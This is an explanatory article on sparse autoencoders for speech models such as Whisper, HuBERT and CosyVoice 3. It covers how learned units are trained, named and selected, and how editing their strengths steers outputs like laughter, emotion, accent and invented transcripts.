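# Editing learned features inside speech models to steer their output

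## What speech models compute and what steering means

Speech models are neural networks that turn speech into text, text into speech, or recordings into compact codes and back. Between input and output they compute long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to recognisable properties of speech, such as a particular consonant, a breath or a laugh. Steering means changing the numbers while the model runs to change its output. If one internal unit is active whenever a speech generator produces laughter, for example, the central question is whether turning that unit up produces laughter.

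In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) found a unit that is active during laughter in CosyVoice 3, a speech generator from Alibaba. When they raised the unit's strength during generation, the average probability of laughter, according to an automatic detector, rose from 0.015 to 0.791. This was not guaranteed, because a unit can be active during laughter without influencing it. The increase alone does not show whether listeners would hear a laugh, or whether the edit preserved the words and the voice.

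### From a recording to a transcript

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is a useful example because researchers have already edited it. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). The software cuts a recording into 30-second segments and converts each one into a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands with one column every 10 milliseconds. Two small convolution layers then merge neighbouring columns, so each time step covers 20 milliseconds and each segment has 1,500 steps.

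The encoder comes next, and is a stack of near-identical processing stages called layers. Whisper uses transformer layers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each time step and update it using information from the other time steps. The smallest Whisper has 4 encoder layers and vectors of 384 numbers, and the largest has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers. A decoder of the same depth and width then produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens already produced. This is called autoregressive generation.

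The decoder first outputs markers, including one for the language or, if the segment contains no speech, one indicating that. It then works much like a text language model with sound as an extra input, and it can go wrong in the same way. Early versions of Whisper often transcribed plausible but almost always incorrect speaker names, because many training transcripts contained names that nobody could infer from the audio. Radford and colleagues removed this behavior with a short round of further training.

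An edit can be made after any encoder layer, where it changes the representation of the sound in 20-millisecond steps, or after any decoder layer, where it changes the choice of the next piece of text. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (2024), Sadov tried an encoder edit on the smallest Whisper model. Turning down a unit that responds to the sound "th" removed "th" from several parts of a transcript. This demonstration used one recording and does not establish a success rate.

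### From a sentence to a waveform

A generator has more parts. In the first version of *CosyVoice* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a language model called the backbone receives the text and autoregressively predicts speech tokens, each a discrete code for a short stretch of audio. An acoustic model then turns the tokens into a spectrogram by flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it in small learned steps towards a spectrogram that fits the tokens and the desired speaker. Finally, a network called a vocoder converts the spectrogram into a waveform. To copy a voice, the user supplies a short recording. The system converts it into speech tokens and places them at the start of the sequence, as if the backbone had already generated them.

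To produce the speech tokens, Du and colleagues split a speech recogniser's encoder in two and put a quantiser between the halves. The quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest of 4,096 stored vectors. Training the combined model to transcribe speech pushes the tokens to preserve the information needed for transcription. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) added emotion recognition, sound-event detection and speaker analysis to the tokeniser's training so that the tokens would capture more of how the words are spoken. CosyVoice 3 uses 25 tokens a second, or one every 40 milliseconds.

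This pipeline offers several places for an edit:

- the backbone's vectors, at the positions of the text or at those of the speech tokens (Koriagin and colleagues chose the speech tokens and left the text positions alone)
- the sequence of speech tokens itself
- the activations of the acoustic model
- the speaker embedding, a single vector that describes the voice

What an edit can change depends on which part of the model is edited. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) assigned timbre to the acoustic model, which receives the speaker embedding and the reference recording. According to *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025), the backbone of that system mainly controls content, emotional expression and duration, while the acoustic model mainly controls speaker identity. Editing the backbone should therefore work better for laughter and tempo than for timbre.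 This division is only a tendency, because Koriagin and colleagues also shifted the perceived gender of CosyVoice 3's voices by editing the backbone.

In the first three CosyVoice systems, the backbone passes only its tokens to the acoustic model, so an edit to the backbone changes the sound only if it changes at least one token. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, whose backbone still predicts tokens but passes its continuous internal vectors to the acoustic model instead. An edit to this backbone could in principle change the sound without changing any tokens, so results from CosyVoice 3 may not carry over to newer designs.

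### Encoders without transcripts, and codecs

In *HuBERT* (2021), Hsu, Bolte and colleagues trained an encoder of the same name without text, unlike both systems above. They sorted short frames of sound into 100 groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They then hid stretches of each recording and trained the network to predict the group labels of the hidden frames from the surrounding audio. For a second round, they clustered the network's own activations into 500 groups and trained on those labels. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the labels come from the audio itself. Like the small Whisper, the base model has 12 layers, uses vectors of 768 numbers and works in steps of 20 milliseconds. It has no decoder, so researchers can see the effect of an edit only by attaching a classifier, recogniser or vocoder.

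An audio codec compresses sound and rebuilds it. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder that are trained together. Many quantisers work in stages. The first codebook gives a rough match, and each later one encodes the error that remains. EnCodec, which is widely used, produces 75 frames a second with up to 32 codebooks of 1,024 entries, or 24 kilobits a second. Mimi, a more recent codec, uses 12.5 frames a second and 8 codebooks, or about 1.1 kilobits a second. Since a codec has to reconstruct the signal, its activations must hold much of the timbre and background noise that a speech recogniser can discard. An edit between the codec's encoder and decoder acts on the sound directly, with no language model choosing tokens in between.

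### Why researchers look for directions

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one time step or token. Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the vector from the previous layer, so the vector after layer *l* is h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + update(*l*). This running sum is called the residual stream. Researchers often edit it because every later layer works from it.

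There is little reason to expect each number in a residual stream vector to mean something on its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could rotate all the axes, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a model with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates. Other parts of a network do have special axes, which researchers call neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

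The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but the interference is small if few features are active at once. Superposition is useful in high-dimensional spaces because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical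 theory of superposition* (2026) states that the condition for superposition is having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

It is less certain how well this describes large models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", but Sadov's inspection of Whisper is consistent with it. One neuron had strong positive values for sounds like "j" and negative values mostly for "s", with an occasional "r" or "t". Another had both its highest and its lowest values on "m". Turning either neuron up or down would be unlikely to change only one feature. Researchers therefore search for directions that combine many coordinates. One method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Another is to subtract the average activation on one set of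 examples from the average on another.

### What steering changes and what it leaves alone

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) defines steering as linear interventions in a model's internal space that guide its behaviour towards a desired outcome. In the simplest case, a researcher picks a layer, adds a multiple of one direction to the activation there, and lets the computation continue. The weights, input text and reference recording stay the same, and removing the edit restores the original model.

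This separates steering from fine-tuning, which alters the weights, and from instructions, which alter the input. Instructions are a strong alternative to steering. After training on 5,000 hours of instruction data, CosyVoice 3 already accepts a "[laughter]" tag in its text and descriptions of more than 100 speaking styles, so a laughter unit does not give the model a new ability. The appeal of such a unit is that it offers continuous control over properties that may have no tag, and causal evidence about how the model works.

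Even when the weights are unchanged, one edit can alter the rest of a sentence, because in an autoregressive backbone a changed token becomes part of the input for every later step. Some of this is likely to be off-target change, meaning change in properties that the edit was supposed to leave alone. A study cannot detect off-target change if it measures only laughter.

### How to tell whether an edit worked

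Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with a reference text. It equals 100 × (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words in the reference. WER counts harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues saw it fall by up to 50% on some datasets once they standardised the spelling and formatting. WER is also undefined when N is zero, as it is for recordings without speech, which are an important test for invented transcripts.

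For a generator, researchers run a recogniser on the synthetic speech and compare the result with the input text, so the score also depends on the recogniser's weaknesses. On one English test set, Du and colleagues report a WER of 2.14% for human recordings and 1.45% for their best version of CosyVoice 3. The model probably does not pronounce English more correctly than people do. Du and colleagues had tuned that version with a reward from a recogniser-like network, which may have made its speech easier for recognisers to transcribe. Recognisers perform worse on expressive speech, so a higher WER after a laughter edit can mean either that words were lost or that the recogniser could not make out intact words.

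Speaker similarity is the cosine between the speaker embeddings of the output and the reference recording, with 1 as a perfect match. The score depends on which network computes the embeddings. On the same English test set, one network scored human recordings higher than the smaller CosyVoice 3 model (0.734 versus 0.718), while another scored the model higher (0.790 versus 0.742). Embeddings can also carry traces of emotion, so an angry rendering may score as a different speaker even when the voice is the same.

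Networks such as UTMOS, trained on listeners' ratings, estimate how natural listeners would rate a clip. Wrong words can have almost no effect on these scores. On difficult Chinese sentences, further tuning cut one CosyVoice 3 model's error rate from 14.15% to 8.26%, but its score from DNSMOS, a similar predictor of audio quality, rose only from 3.75 to 3.80.

Emotion classifiers assign a clip to a category such as happy or sad, but they may respond partly to the script. The smaller CosyVoice 3 model conveyed sadness in 70% of cases when the text matched the intended emotion and in 42% when the text was unrelated. A fair test of an emotion edit should therefore use neutral sentences. Gender classifiers return a probability that a voice is male or female, which reduces perceived gender to a single axis. In Koriagin and colleagues' test, the unedited CosyVoice 3 output had a mean "male" probability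 of 0.629, but this average pools male and female reference voices and may not describe any one of them.

Listener ratings come closest to measuring what most users care about. The standard one is the mean opinion score, an average of ratings from 1 to 5. It is slow to collect and often imprecise. For example, *Speech Resynthesis from Discrete Disentangled Self-Supervised Representations* (Polyak, Adi and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 4.08 ± 0.66 for real recordings in one dataset. A naturalness rating also doesn't show whether listeners heard the intended emotion. To test that, raters in *Textless Speech Emotion Conversion using Discrete & Decomposed Representations* (Kreuk, Polyak and colleagues, 2021) chose the emotion from a list. Even for real acted recordings, they picked the intended label only 86% of the time for amusement and 76% for disgust, so 100% is not a realistic target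 for an edited voice.

### An older kind of learned unit

Those two papers from 2021 belong to an earlier line of work in which a "unit" was the number of a cluster of activations. Polyak and colleagues clustered HuBERT's activations into 100 groups and replaced each time step with its group number. From these codes, a separate pitch code and a speaker embedding, a vocoder could rebuild the speech, and swapping the speaker embedding changed the voice. Kreuk and colleagues edited the codes themselves, training a network to translate the code sequence of, say, an amused sentence into that of a sleepy one, which could involve deleting laughter and inserting a yawn. Training the network first on damaged code sequences reduced the WER of the converted speech from 85% to 24%. When the original codes were kept and combined with a new emotion label and newly predicted timing and pitch, 79% of raters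 heard amusement. Rewriting the codes as well raised this only to 85%.

Part of the difficulty is what information the codes preserve. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) cites findings that HuBERT codes correspond to events smaller than a phoneme, and that codes from layer 4 make pitch and speaker information more accessible than codes from layer 9 do, but phoneme information less so. The CosyVoice models replaced HuBERT codes with tokens from a supervised recogniser, which Du and colleagues found better at preserving both content and speaker similarity. *Comparing Unsupervised and Supervised Semantic Speech Tokens* (2025) reports a similar advantage for supervised tokens in recognising children's speech. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) still uses clustered codes to carry content while changing duration. But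 each time step gets exactly one code, so an editor can only swap one code for another. The units of a sparse autoencoder have adjustable strengths, and dozens can be active in the same 40 milliseconds, so an editor can turn up laughter while a word continues.

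## How units are learned from speech activations and given names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its units from activations alone, without transcripts or labels such as "laughter". After training, each unit is identified only by its position in a list, so researchers have to work out what it responds to. Learning and naming can fail separately. An SAE can reproduce activations accurately with units that people can't interpret, and researchers can give a sensible unit the wrong name.

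### The sparse autoencoder step by step

The network consists of an encoder and a decoder, and each is little more than one matrix multiplication:

z = σ(E x + a)

x̂ = D z + b

Here x is one activation, for example the 768 numbers that the small Whisper model holds for one 20-millisecond step. Each row of the matrix E holds one unit's pattern, and multiplying the row by x gives a number that measures how well the activation matches that pattern. The vector a adds a learned offset to each of these numbers. The sparsity rule σ then sets most of them to zero, which gives z, the list of unit strengths. Each column of the matrix D is the direction that one unit writes into the activation, and b is a fixed vector that the decoder always adds. The reconstruction x̂ is b plus a few columns of D, weighted by their strengths in z. In steering, an editor changes a strength in z, and the matching column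 of D determines how the activation changes.

Training adjusts E, a, D and b to reduce a loss. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write its general form as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z) + α A

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(z) penalizes using too many units, with weight λ. A is an auxiliary term that keeps units from falling out of use, with a small weight α (unrelated to the steering strength, also written α in papers). Many recipes leave out one or both of the last two terms.

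In the older method, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S(z) is the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 penalty. This penalty shrinks every strength, including those of units that belong in the reconstruction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced it with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero. The researcher then chooses the number of active units directly instead of searching for a value of λ that produces it.

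TopK allots the same number of units to a moment of silence as to a laugh in the middle of a word. BatchTopK, from Bussmann and colleagues, instead keeps the n × k largest strengths across a batch of n activations, so complex moments can use more units than simple ones. With k = 50 and a batch of 2,500 activations, it keeps 125,000 strengths. On activations from the text model GPT-2, the number of active units ranged from one to more than 80 per token, and the reconstructions were more accurate than with TopK. Because a unit's activity depends on what else is in the batch, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training and set any strength below it to zero. The threshold is the average across batches of the smallest strength kept.

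Some units stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues call a unit dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% of units died when they did nothing to prevent it. To reduce this, they initialized each unit's encoder row to be identical to its decoder column and used an auxiliary term that trains dead units to reconstruct the error, x − x̂, left by the active units. With both changes, only 7% of units were dead in a dictionary of 16 million. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses the same kind of auxiliary term inside a speech generator. Even so, Sadov found many dead units in a TopK dictionary for the smallest Whisper, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, dead units become more common under BatchTopK when k is low, although many of them still fire very occasionally.

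A dictionary can also reconstruct activations accurately without being useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active unit per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, but would reveal no structure. Researchers therefore need other evidence that the units correspond to something in the speech.

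### Early dictionaries and what they promised about control

The first evidence came from *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), in which Ellena Reid trained SAEs on the encoder of the smallest Whisper model. To name a unit, Reid searched 10,000 two-second clips for those that activated it most, amplified the sound around the peak, and listened. Several units clearly responded to single sounds such as "r", "n", "p" and "l".

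Reid also found a weakness in this method while examining individual neurons. The strongest clips for one neuron suggested a single sound, but clips across its whole range of activity contained "sh", "ch" and "j". A learned unit named only from its top clips could be misnamed in the same way. Reid removed words from a transcript by replacing the encoder's output for the first second of a recording with its output for blank padding. This deleted everything in that second, and Reid did not turn any learned unit up or down.

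The first dictionary in Sadov's 2024 project had only 200 units, which tended to respond to groups of similar sounds. A larger one, trained on the largest Whisper, contained a unit that was active in the gaps between words where a writer would put a comma. When Sadov multiplied its strength by 100, the transcript of one recording filled with commas. Like the removal of "th" in the smallest model, this is a real test of control, but it used a single recording and did not measure what else changed. The notes to *FREUD*, Sadov's software for this work, recommend searching in the opposite direction from Reid, by starting with a clip that contains the sound of interest, listing the units most active on it, and checking whether they respond to the same sound in other recordings.

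In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) studied HuBERT, a speech encoder trained without transcripts. Parra collected 762,438 activations (about four hours of speech) from the last layer of the large version and used them to train a dictionary of 4,096 units with an L1 penalty, aiming for about 3% of the units to be active at once. The ten units whose strengths varied most were active in short bursts. Some high-variance units responded mainly to affricates (sounds like "ch"), while others were active for every category of sound. Parra concluded that the units were only partly specific.

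Parra made the most explicit proposal for control among these early studies. A variant called the Q-SAE adds a short random vector to the list of strengths before decoding, and a second network has to recover that vector from the reconstruction. This forces the decoder to let the vector affect its output, so a user could later adjust the vector to edit a phoneme, for instance. Parra trained the Q-SAE but chose the plain autoencoder for the analysis, described the variant as still under development, and tested no edits with either. It is also unclear what adjusting the vector would do, because the vector is random and nothing in the training ties it to a property that a user would want to change.

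### How stable the units are

In a much larger study of both encoders, Aparin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK dictionary on every layer of the small Whisper encoder and of HuBERT's base model, using just under 2,800 hours of audio for each. About 40% of the activations came from speech, 45% from music and 15% from other sounds. Each dictionary has 6,144 units, eight times the length of the activation, with an average of 50 active per time step. A dictionary four times larger reconstructed the activations about equally well but left a larger share of its units unused. Aparin and colleagues used no auxiliary term.

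If the units reflect structure in the speech model, training again from a different random start should find many of the same ones. To test this, Aparin and colleagues counted the time steps at which two units were both active and divided by the number at which at least one was. A ratio above 0.5 counted as a match. They summarise the result as more than half of the units recurring, but the figures vary a great deal by layer. They give this comparison for HuBERT only, and on recorded speech the share of units with a match was:

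| HuBERT layer | Units with a match in the second run | Share of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

On environmental sounds, the share never exceeded 44%. The stability claim therefore holds for late layers and speech, but much less well elsewhere. An editing result that depends on one early-layer unit may be hard to reproduce with a newly trained dictionary.

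Only 50 to 180 units matched across HuBERT and Whisper, depending on the layer, which is less than 3% of the dictionary. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and objectives. The test is strict, since two units for the same sound would fail it if one switched on a little later, but the result suggests that researchers will have to search for units afresh in each speech model. The method also did not suit the codec EnCodec, where the number of live units was close to the length of the original activation. Aparin and colleagues judged this representation too dense and dropped it.

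### How many units carry one property

Aparin and colleagues also tested how widely a property is spread across the dictionary by removing units until a classifier could no longer detect it. For the letter "A", they used recordings of five people pronouncing English letters. They ranked HuBERT's units by how well each one separated "A" from the other vowels, removed them in that order, and retrained a simple classifier after every removal. "A" became almost unrecognisable after they removed 1,152 units, about 19% of the dictionary. The other vowels remained easy to recognise until more than 27% had been removed, so "A" depends on at least partly different units.

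Accent was spread across more units. Aparin and colleagues had to remove about 2,000 units, almost a third of the dictionary, to erase the differences between American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish speakers. They contrast this with text models, where other researchers removed concepts such as gender or occupation by deleting only tens of units. The larger number for accent is not very surprising, because an accent affects vowels, consonants, rhythm and intonation together.

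The number of units that must be removed to hide a vowel depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard constraint on the size of the classifier's weights (regularisation), removing 160 to 400 units was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the unconstrained classifier because it can use any remaining trace of the vowel, but they had fewer recordings than units and report that it converged poorly.

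When Aparin and colleagues added units one at a time instead of removing them, the best one or two were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy. Hundreds of other units hold weaker copies of the same information, which makes removing a property harder than adding one. Switching off one unit will rarely eliminate the property, but turning one up might still produce it. Both experiments tested what a classifier can detect in the activations, not what a recogniser would transcribe or a listener would hear.

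### Names from alignments, labels and captions

Naming 6,144 units at each of 12 layers by listening to clips is impractical, so Aparin and colleagues automated the naming in several ways. For phonemes, they used software that aligns a transcript with its recording and marks when each phoneme occurs. They named a unit after a phoneme if that phoneme occurred in more than half of the time steps when the unit was active. On 1,000 new recordings, at least one active unit had the correct name in 92% of time steps for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This criterion is generous because dozens of units are active at once, and a time step counts as correct even if many of them have wrong names.

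For events such as laughter, researchers searched labelled datasets for single units whose strength separated one label from everything else. They kept a unit if its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of events detected, exceeded 0.5 at some threshold. They found units for laughter, sighing and sneezing in both models and one for whispering in HuBERT, with an F1 score of 0.6, but no reliable unit for breathing or animal sounds. This method can only find properties that are already labelled.

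Captions can, in principle, name units that a dataset's labels don't cover. Aparin and colleagues joined the audio from moments when a unit was active, cut it into two-second pieces, ran a captioning model on each piece, and used the language model GPT-4o mini to merge the captions into one description. The descriptions included "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", which were missing from the datasets' labels. The descriptions were poor for speech because the captioning model had been trained mainly on music and sound effects. For example, a unit that responded to the syllable "ba" was described as "a man is speaking".

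*AR&D* (2026) similarly combines retrieval and captions for language models that accept audio, but first filters out units that do not appear to respond to a single concept. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argued that audio models could not yet describe units as reliably as language models do for text, and related units to pitch, loudness and timbre instead. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) decides the units' roles in advance. It trains the dictionary together with labelled tasks and divides its active units into one group for what is said and another for how it is said. This gives each unit a broad role but not a name as specific as "laughter".

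### A worked case: naming units in CosyVoice 3

Koriagin and colleagues faced an extra problem in CosyVoice 3, because its backbone processes text and speech tokens in a single sequence. A unit might respond to the written word "laughing", to the sound of a laugh, or to both. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 16,384 units, 50 of them active per token on average, on about 250 million tokens, and named the units as follows:

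1. For each unit, they found the 20 positions in the data at which it was most active.
2. If at least 80% of these were speech tokens, they classed the unit as audio. If at most 20% were, they classed it as text. Everything in between was mixed.
3. For text positions, they extracted the surrounding words and marked the active token. For speech positions, they cut out one second of audio centred on the active token.
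4. They gave the five strongest examples to Gemini 3.0 Pro, Google's multimodal model, and asked for one sentence describing what the examples had in common.
5. They then gave Gemini that sentence with a shuffled set of new examples, some from the same unit and some from other units, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how well each one matched.

They summarised the ratings as an AUROC, the probability that a random example from the unit gets a higher rating than a random example from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1. They scored all 668 mixed units at layer 20, along with 668 of each of the other types. Text units reached 0.921, audio units 0.653 and mixed units 0.558.

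Text labels are mostly dependable. One unit responds to "British" in descriptions of a speaker's accent, and another to four-digit years. Some audio units also have excellent labels, such as the consonant /k/ or the ending "-ing", but an average of 0.653 means many audio labels are only slightly better than chance. Most mixed labels are close to useless, with a few clear exceptions such as a unit that responds to the word "middle" in both text and speech. The unreliable audio labels are inconvenient for steering, since an editor who wants to change the sound of a voice will mostly search the audio units.

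Another problem with the scores, which Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same model wrote the labels and graded them. Testing on new examples does not remove this problem. If Gemini regularly mistakes a creaky voice for heavy breathing, it will write "heavy breathing" as the label and then give high ratings to new clips of creaky voices. Such shared mistakes tend to inflate the scores, so the true accuracy of the audio labels could be lower than the score of 0.653.

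However, a poor listener can also lower scores. If Gemini cannot identify which of several sounds falls in the middle of a one-second clip, it will give a correct label for /k/ a low rating. The AUROC therefore depends on the quality of the unit, the label and the listener, and it is hard to tell which of them caused a low value.

Koriagin and colleagues took their comparison examples from other units in general, rather than from units with similar directions, so a label that is too broad can still pass. Gao and colleagues describe a text-model unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label covering every use of "stop" scored well. The audio label "A man is speaking" is too broad in the same way.

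Work on text models offers partial remedies. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two language models from different developers, which write descriptions and test each other's. The tests include harder examples in which a similar unit is active but the target is not. A second scorer would expose errors specific to Gemini, but not those that all current audio models share. Scores from different studies may still not be comparable, because choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variance in such scores, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). Koriagin and colleagues say they still need human ratings and a test with a different scoring model.

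Evidence from outside the loop is more convincing. *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) compares units with pitch and energy computed from the audio and with properties that people labelled, such as whispering. When Koriagin and colleagues raised the strength of their laughter unit, a separate laughter detector registered the change, but this supports only the labels of the few units they steered, not those of the other 16,000. Even a correct label can fit more than one unit. Koriagin and colleagues list one unit as "the sound of human laughter", with an AUROC of 0.75, but they used a different unit to produce laughter.

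### How the mix of units changes with depth

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the sorting at layers throughout the backbone, which they number from 0 to 23. The proportions shift considerably:

| Layer | Text units | Audio units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 74.3% | 4.1% |
| 23 | 83.1% | 14.3% | 2.6% |

Mixed units are most common at layer 12, where they make up 47.3% of the dictionary, and fall to 40.9% at layer 14. They then become rare, and audio units are the most common type from layer 16 onward. Koriagin and colleagues interpret this as the backbone first combining text with sound and then determining the sound it is about to generate. Their label scores rank in the same order at the other layers tested, at 0.90 to 0.94 for text units, 0.65 to 0.72 for audio units and 0.53 to 0.69 for mixed units.

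The reversal at layer 23 is harder to explain, because the model still has to predict a speech token at that point. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the last layer moves back towards a space aligned with the text vocabulary. They also note that the sequences they recorded there were much shorter and contained mostly text positions, so at least part of the reversal may come from the data rather than the layer.

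The layers richest in audio units are also harder for the dictionary to reproduce. In the first third of the backbone, the reconstruction accounts for 97% to 99% of the variance in the activations. At layer 20, where Koriagin and colleagues found the units they later steered, it accounts for 82%, the lowest in the network. Reconstruction at that layer is about 8 percentage points worse for speech tokens than for text.

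## How units are selected and changed

To edit a speech model through an SAE, a researcher has to choose which units to change and how to change their strengths. The units' labels are rarely enough to make the first choice, because many are unreliable or fit several units, and a property such as anger may have no unit named after it. Most researchers therefore rank the units by a score computed from labelled recordings or trial edits.

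### Choosing units with a classifier

In the AudioSAE study, Aparin and colleagues looked for units linked to Whisper's invented transcripts. They took recordings without speech, labelled each one by whether Whisper classed it as speech, and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the unit strengths:

P(invented) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + c)))

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the strengths, c is a constant, and β holds one learned weight per unit. They kept the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and set the sign of each edit to

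s(j) = −sign(β(j))

The edit turns down units that predict an invented transcript and turns up units that predict the absence of one. The classifier is trained only on non-speech recordings, so it cannot succeed just by telling speech from noise.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) added two safeguards. They divided each unit's strengths by their maximum before training, so that its numerical range does not determine its weight, and they averaged the weights over five splits of the data. However, they kept some sound-effect clips labelled as containing speech, music or human sounds in the training set, so a selected unit could still respond to real voices. Correlated units are also a problem, because the classifier may divide the weight between two units that carry the same information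 and so lower both in the ranking.

### Choosing units by how often they fire

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* uses matched sentences instead. The researchers had the speech generator IndexTTS2 read the same texts in the same voices, with either an emotional or a neutral recording as the style reference. The score of unit i is

Δ(i) = (1/N) Σ [a(i, emotional) − a(i, neutral)]

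where the sum runs over N matched pairs, and a is 1 if the unit is active at any point in the sentence and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that the unit was active in every emotional sentence and in none of the neutral ones. All six of the top anger units reached it.

Matching the text and voice prevents units from scoring high because they respond to particular words or speakers. Counting the sentences in which a unit fires, rather than averaging how strongly it fires, stops one extreme value from dominating the score. However, the scores could still reflect differences other than emotion, because the emotional and neutral style references are different recordings. Sentences that take longer to say also give each unit more chances to fire, so slow, sad speech could raise some scores.

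The researchers compared this sentence-level rule with one based on the size of the activations and one that counts individual speech tokens. They used an emotion-recognition model to produce embeddings of the edited speech and of real emotional speech, then measured the cosine similarity between them. For anger, the sentence-level rule scored 0.912, against 0.822 and 0.825 for the alternatives. For sadness, the gap was much smaller (0.880 against 0.866 and 0.864).

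Matched pairs are not available for recordings of real people grouped by age, gender or accent. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compared two groups of speakers, A and B, directly:

s(i) = (r(i, A) − r(i, B)) / (r(i, A) + r(i, B) + λτ)

Here r(i, A) is the average number of time steps per recording in group A at which unit i is active, and τ is the median of r(i, A) + r(i, B) among units that are active at least once. Wang and colleagues set λ to 100 and selected the top 30 units for each group.

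Dividing by the total keeps units that fire often in all speech from scoring high when the relative difference between groups is small. The term λτ keeps rarely active units from scoring high by chance. Suppose τ is 1. Without λτ, a unit that fires 30 times per recording in group A and 10 times in group B would score 0.5, while a unit that fires 0.2 times in A and never in B would get the maximum score of 1. With λτ, the scores are 0.14 and 0.002.

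With λ at 100, however, the constant is much larger than the total for most units. The ranking is then close to one by the plain difference, r(i, A) − r(i, B), and does little to keep frequently active units from ranking high. The formula also doesn't divide by the length of the recordings, so a group with longer recordings gets higher counts for every unit. It doesn't control for words or recording conditions either. Wang and colleagues drew their data from a collection of 11 datasets, and if one accent came mostly from one dataset, a unit that responds to that dataset's background noise could be mistaken for an accent unit. They also selected the units using the same recordings they later edited.

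### Choosing units by trial edits

All these scores measure association, which does not show that a unit influences the speech. Koriagin and colleagues addressed this by generating a few edited samples for each candidate unit and scoring the audio with external classifiers for properties such as laughter, emotion and accent. A simple version of such a score is

C(i) = average classifier output with unit i edited − average classifier output without the edit

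Researchers can select a unit by changing it, generating speech, and scoring the result with a classifier. This rules out units that predict a property without affecting it, but it requires new speech for every candidate, which takes a lot of computation for a dictionary of 16,384 units. It also favours units whose effects the classifier misjudges, such as one that produces a noise a laughter detector confuses with a laugh. When researchers try many candidates on a few samples each, the best score will be partly luck. The chosen unit therefore needs a second test on new sentences, ideally with a different classifier or with listeners.

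### Changing the strengths

After choosing the units, researchers change their strengths in four main ways. In the formulas, z is a unit's current strength, z′ is its new strength, α is the steering strength, and s is +1 to turn the unit up or −1 to turn it down.

- **Adding a fixed amount:** z′ = z + αs. The AudioSAE study and the IndexTTS2 emotion study both use this edit.
- **Adding a scaled amount:** z′ = z + αsm, where m is the unit's usual strength. Koriagin and colleagues use this edit, and so does the later Whisper study.
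- **Multiplying:** z′ = z × α if s is +1, and z′ = z / α if s is −1.
- **Overwriting, or clamping:** z′ = α, whatever the current strength.

Adding a fixed amount can overwhelm a unit whose strength is normally small and barely affect one whose strength is normally large. Scaling the amount by m corrects for this. Fixed and scaled additions can both switch on a unit that was off, which is useful for adding a laugh to a sentence.

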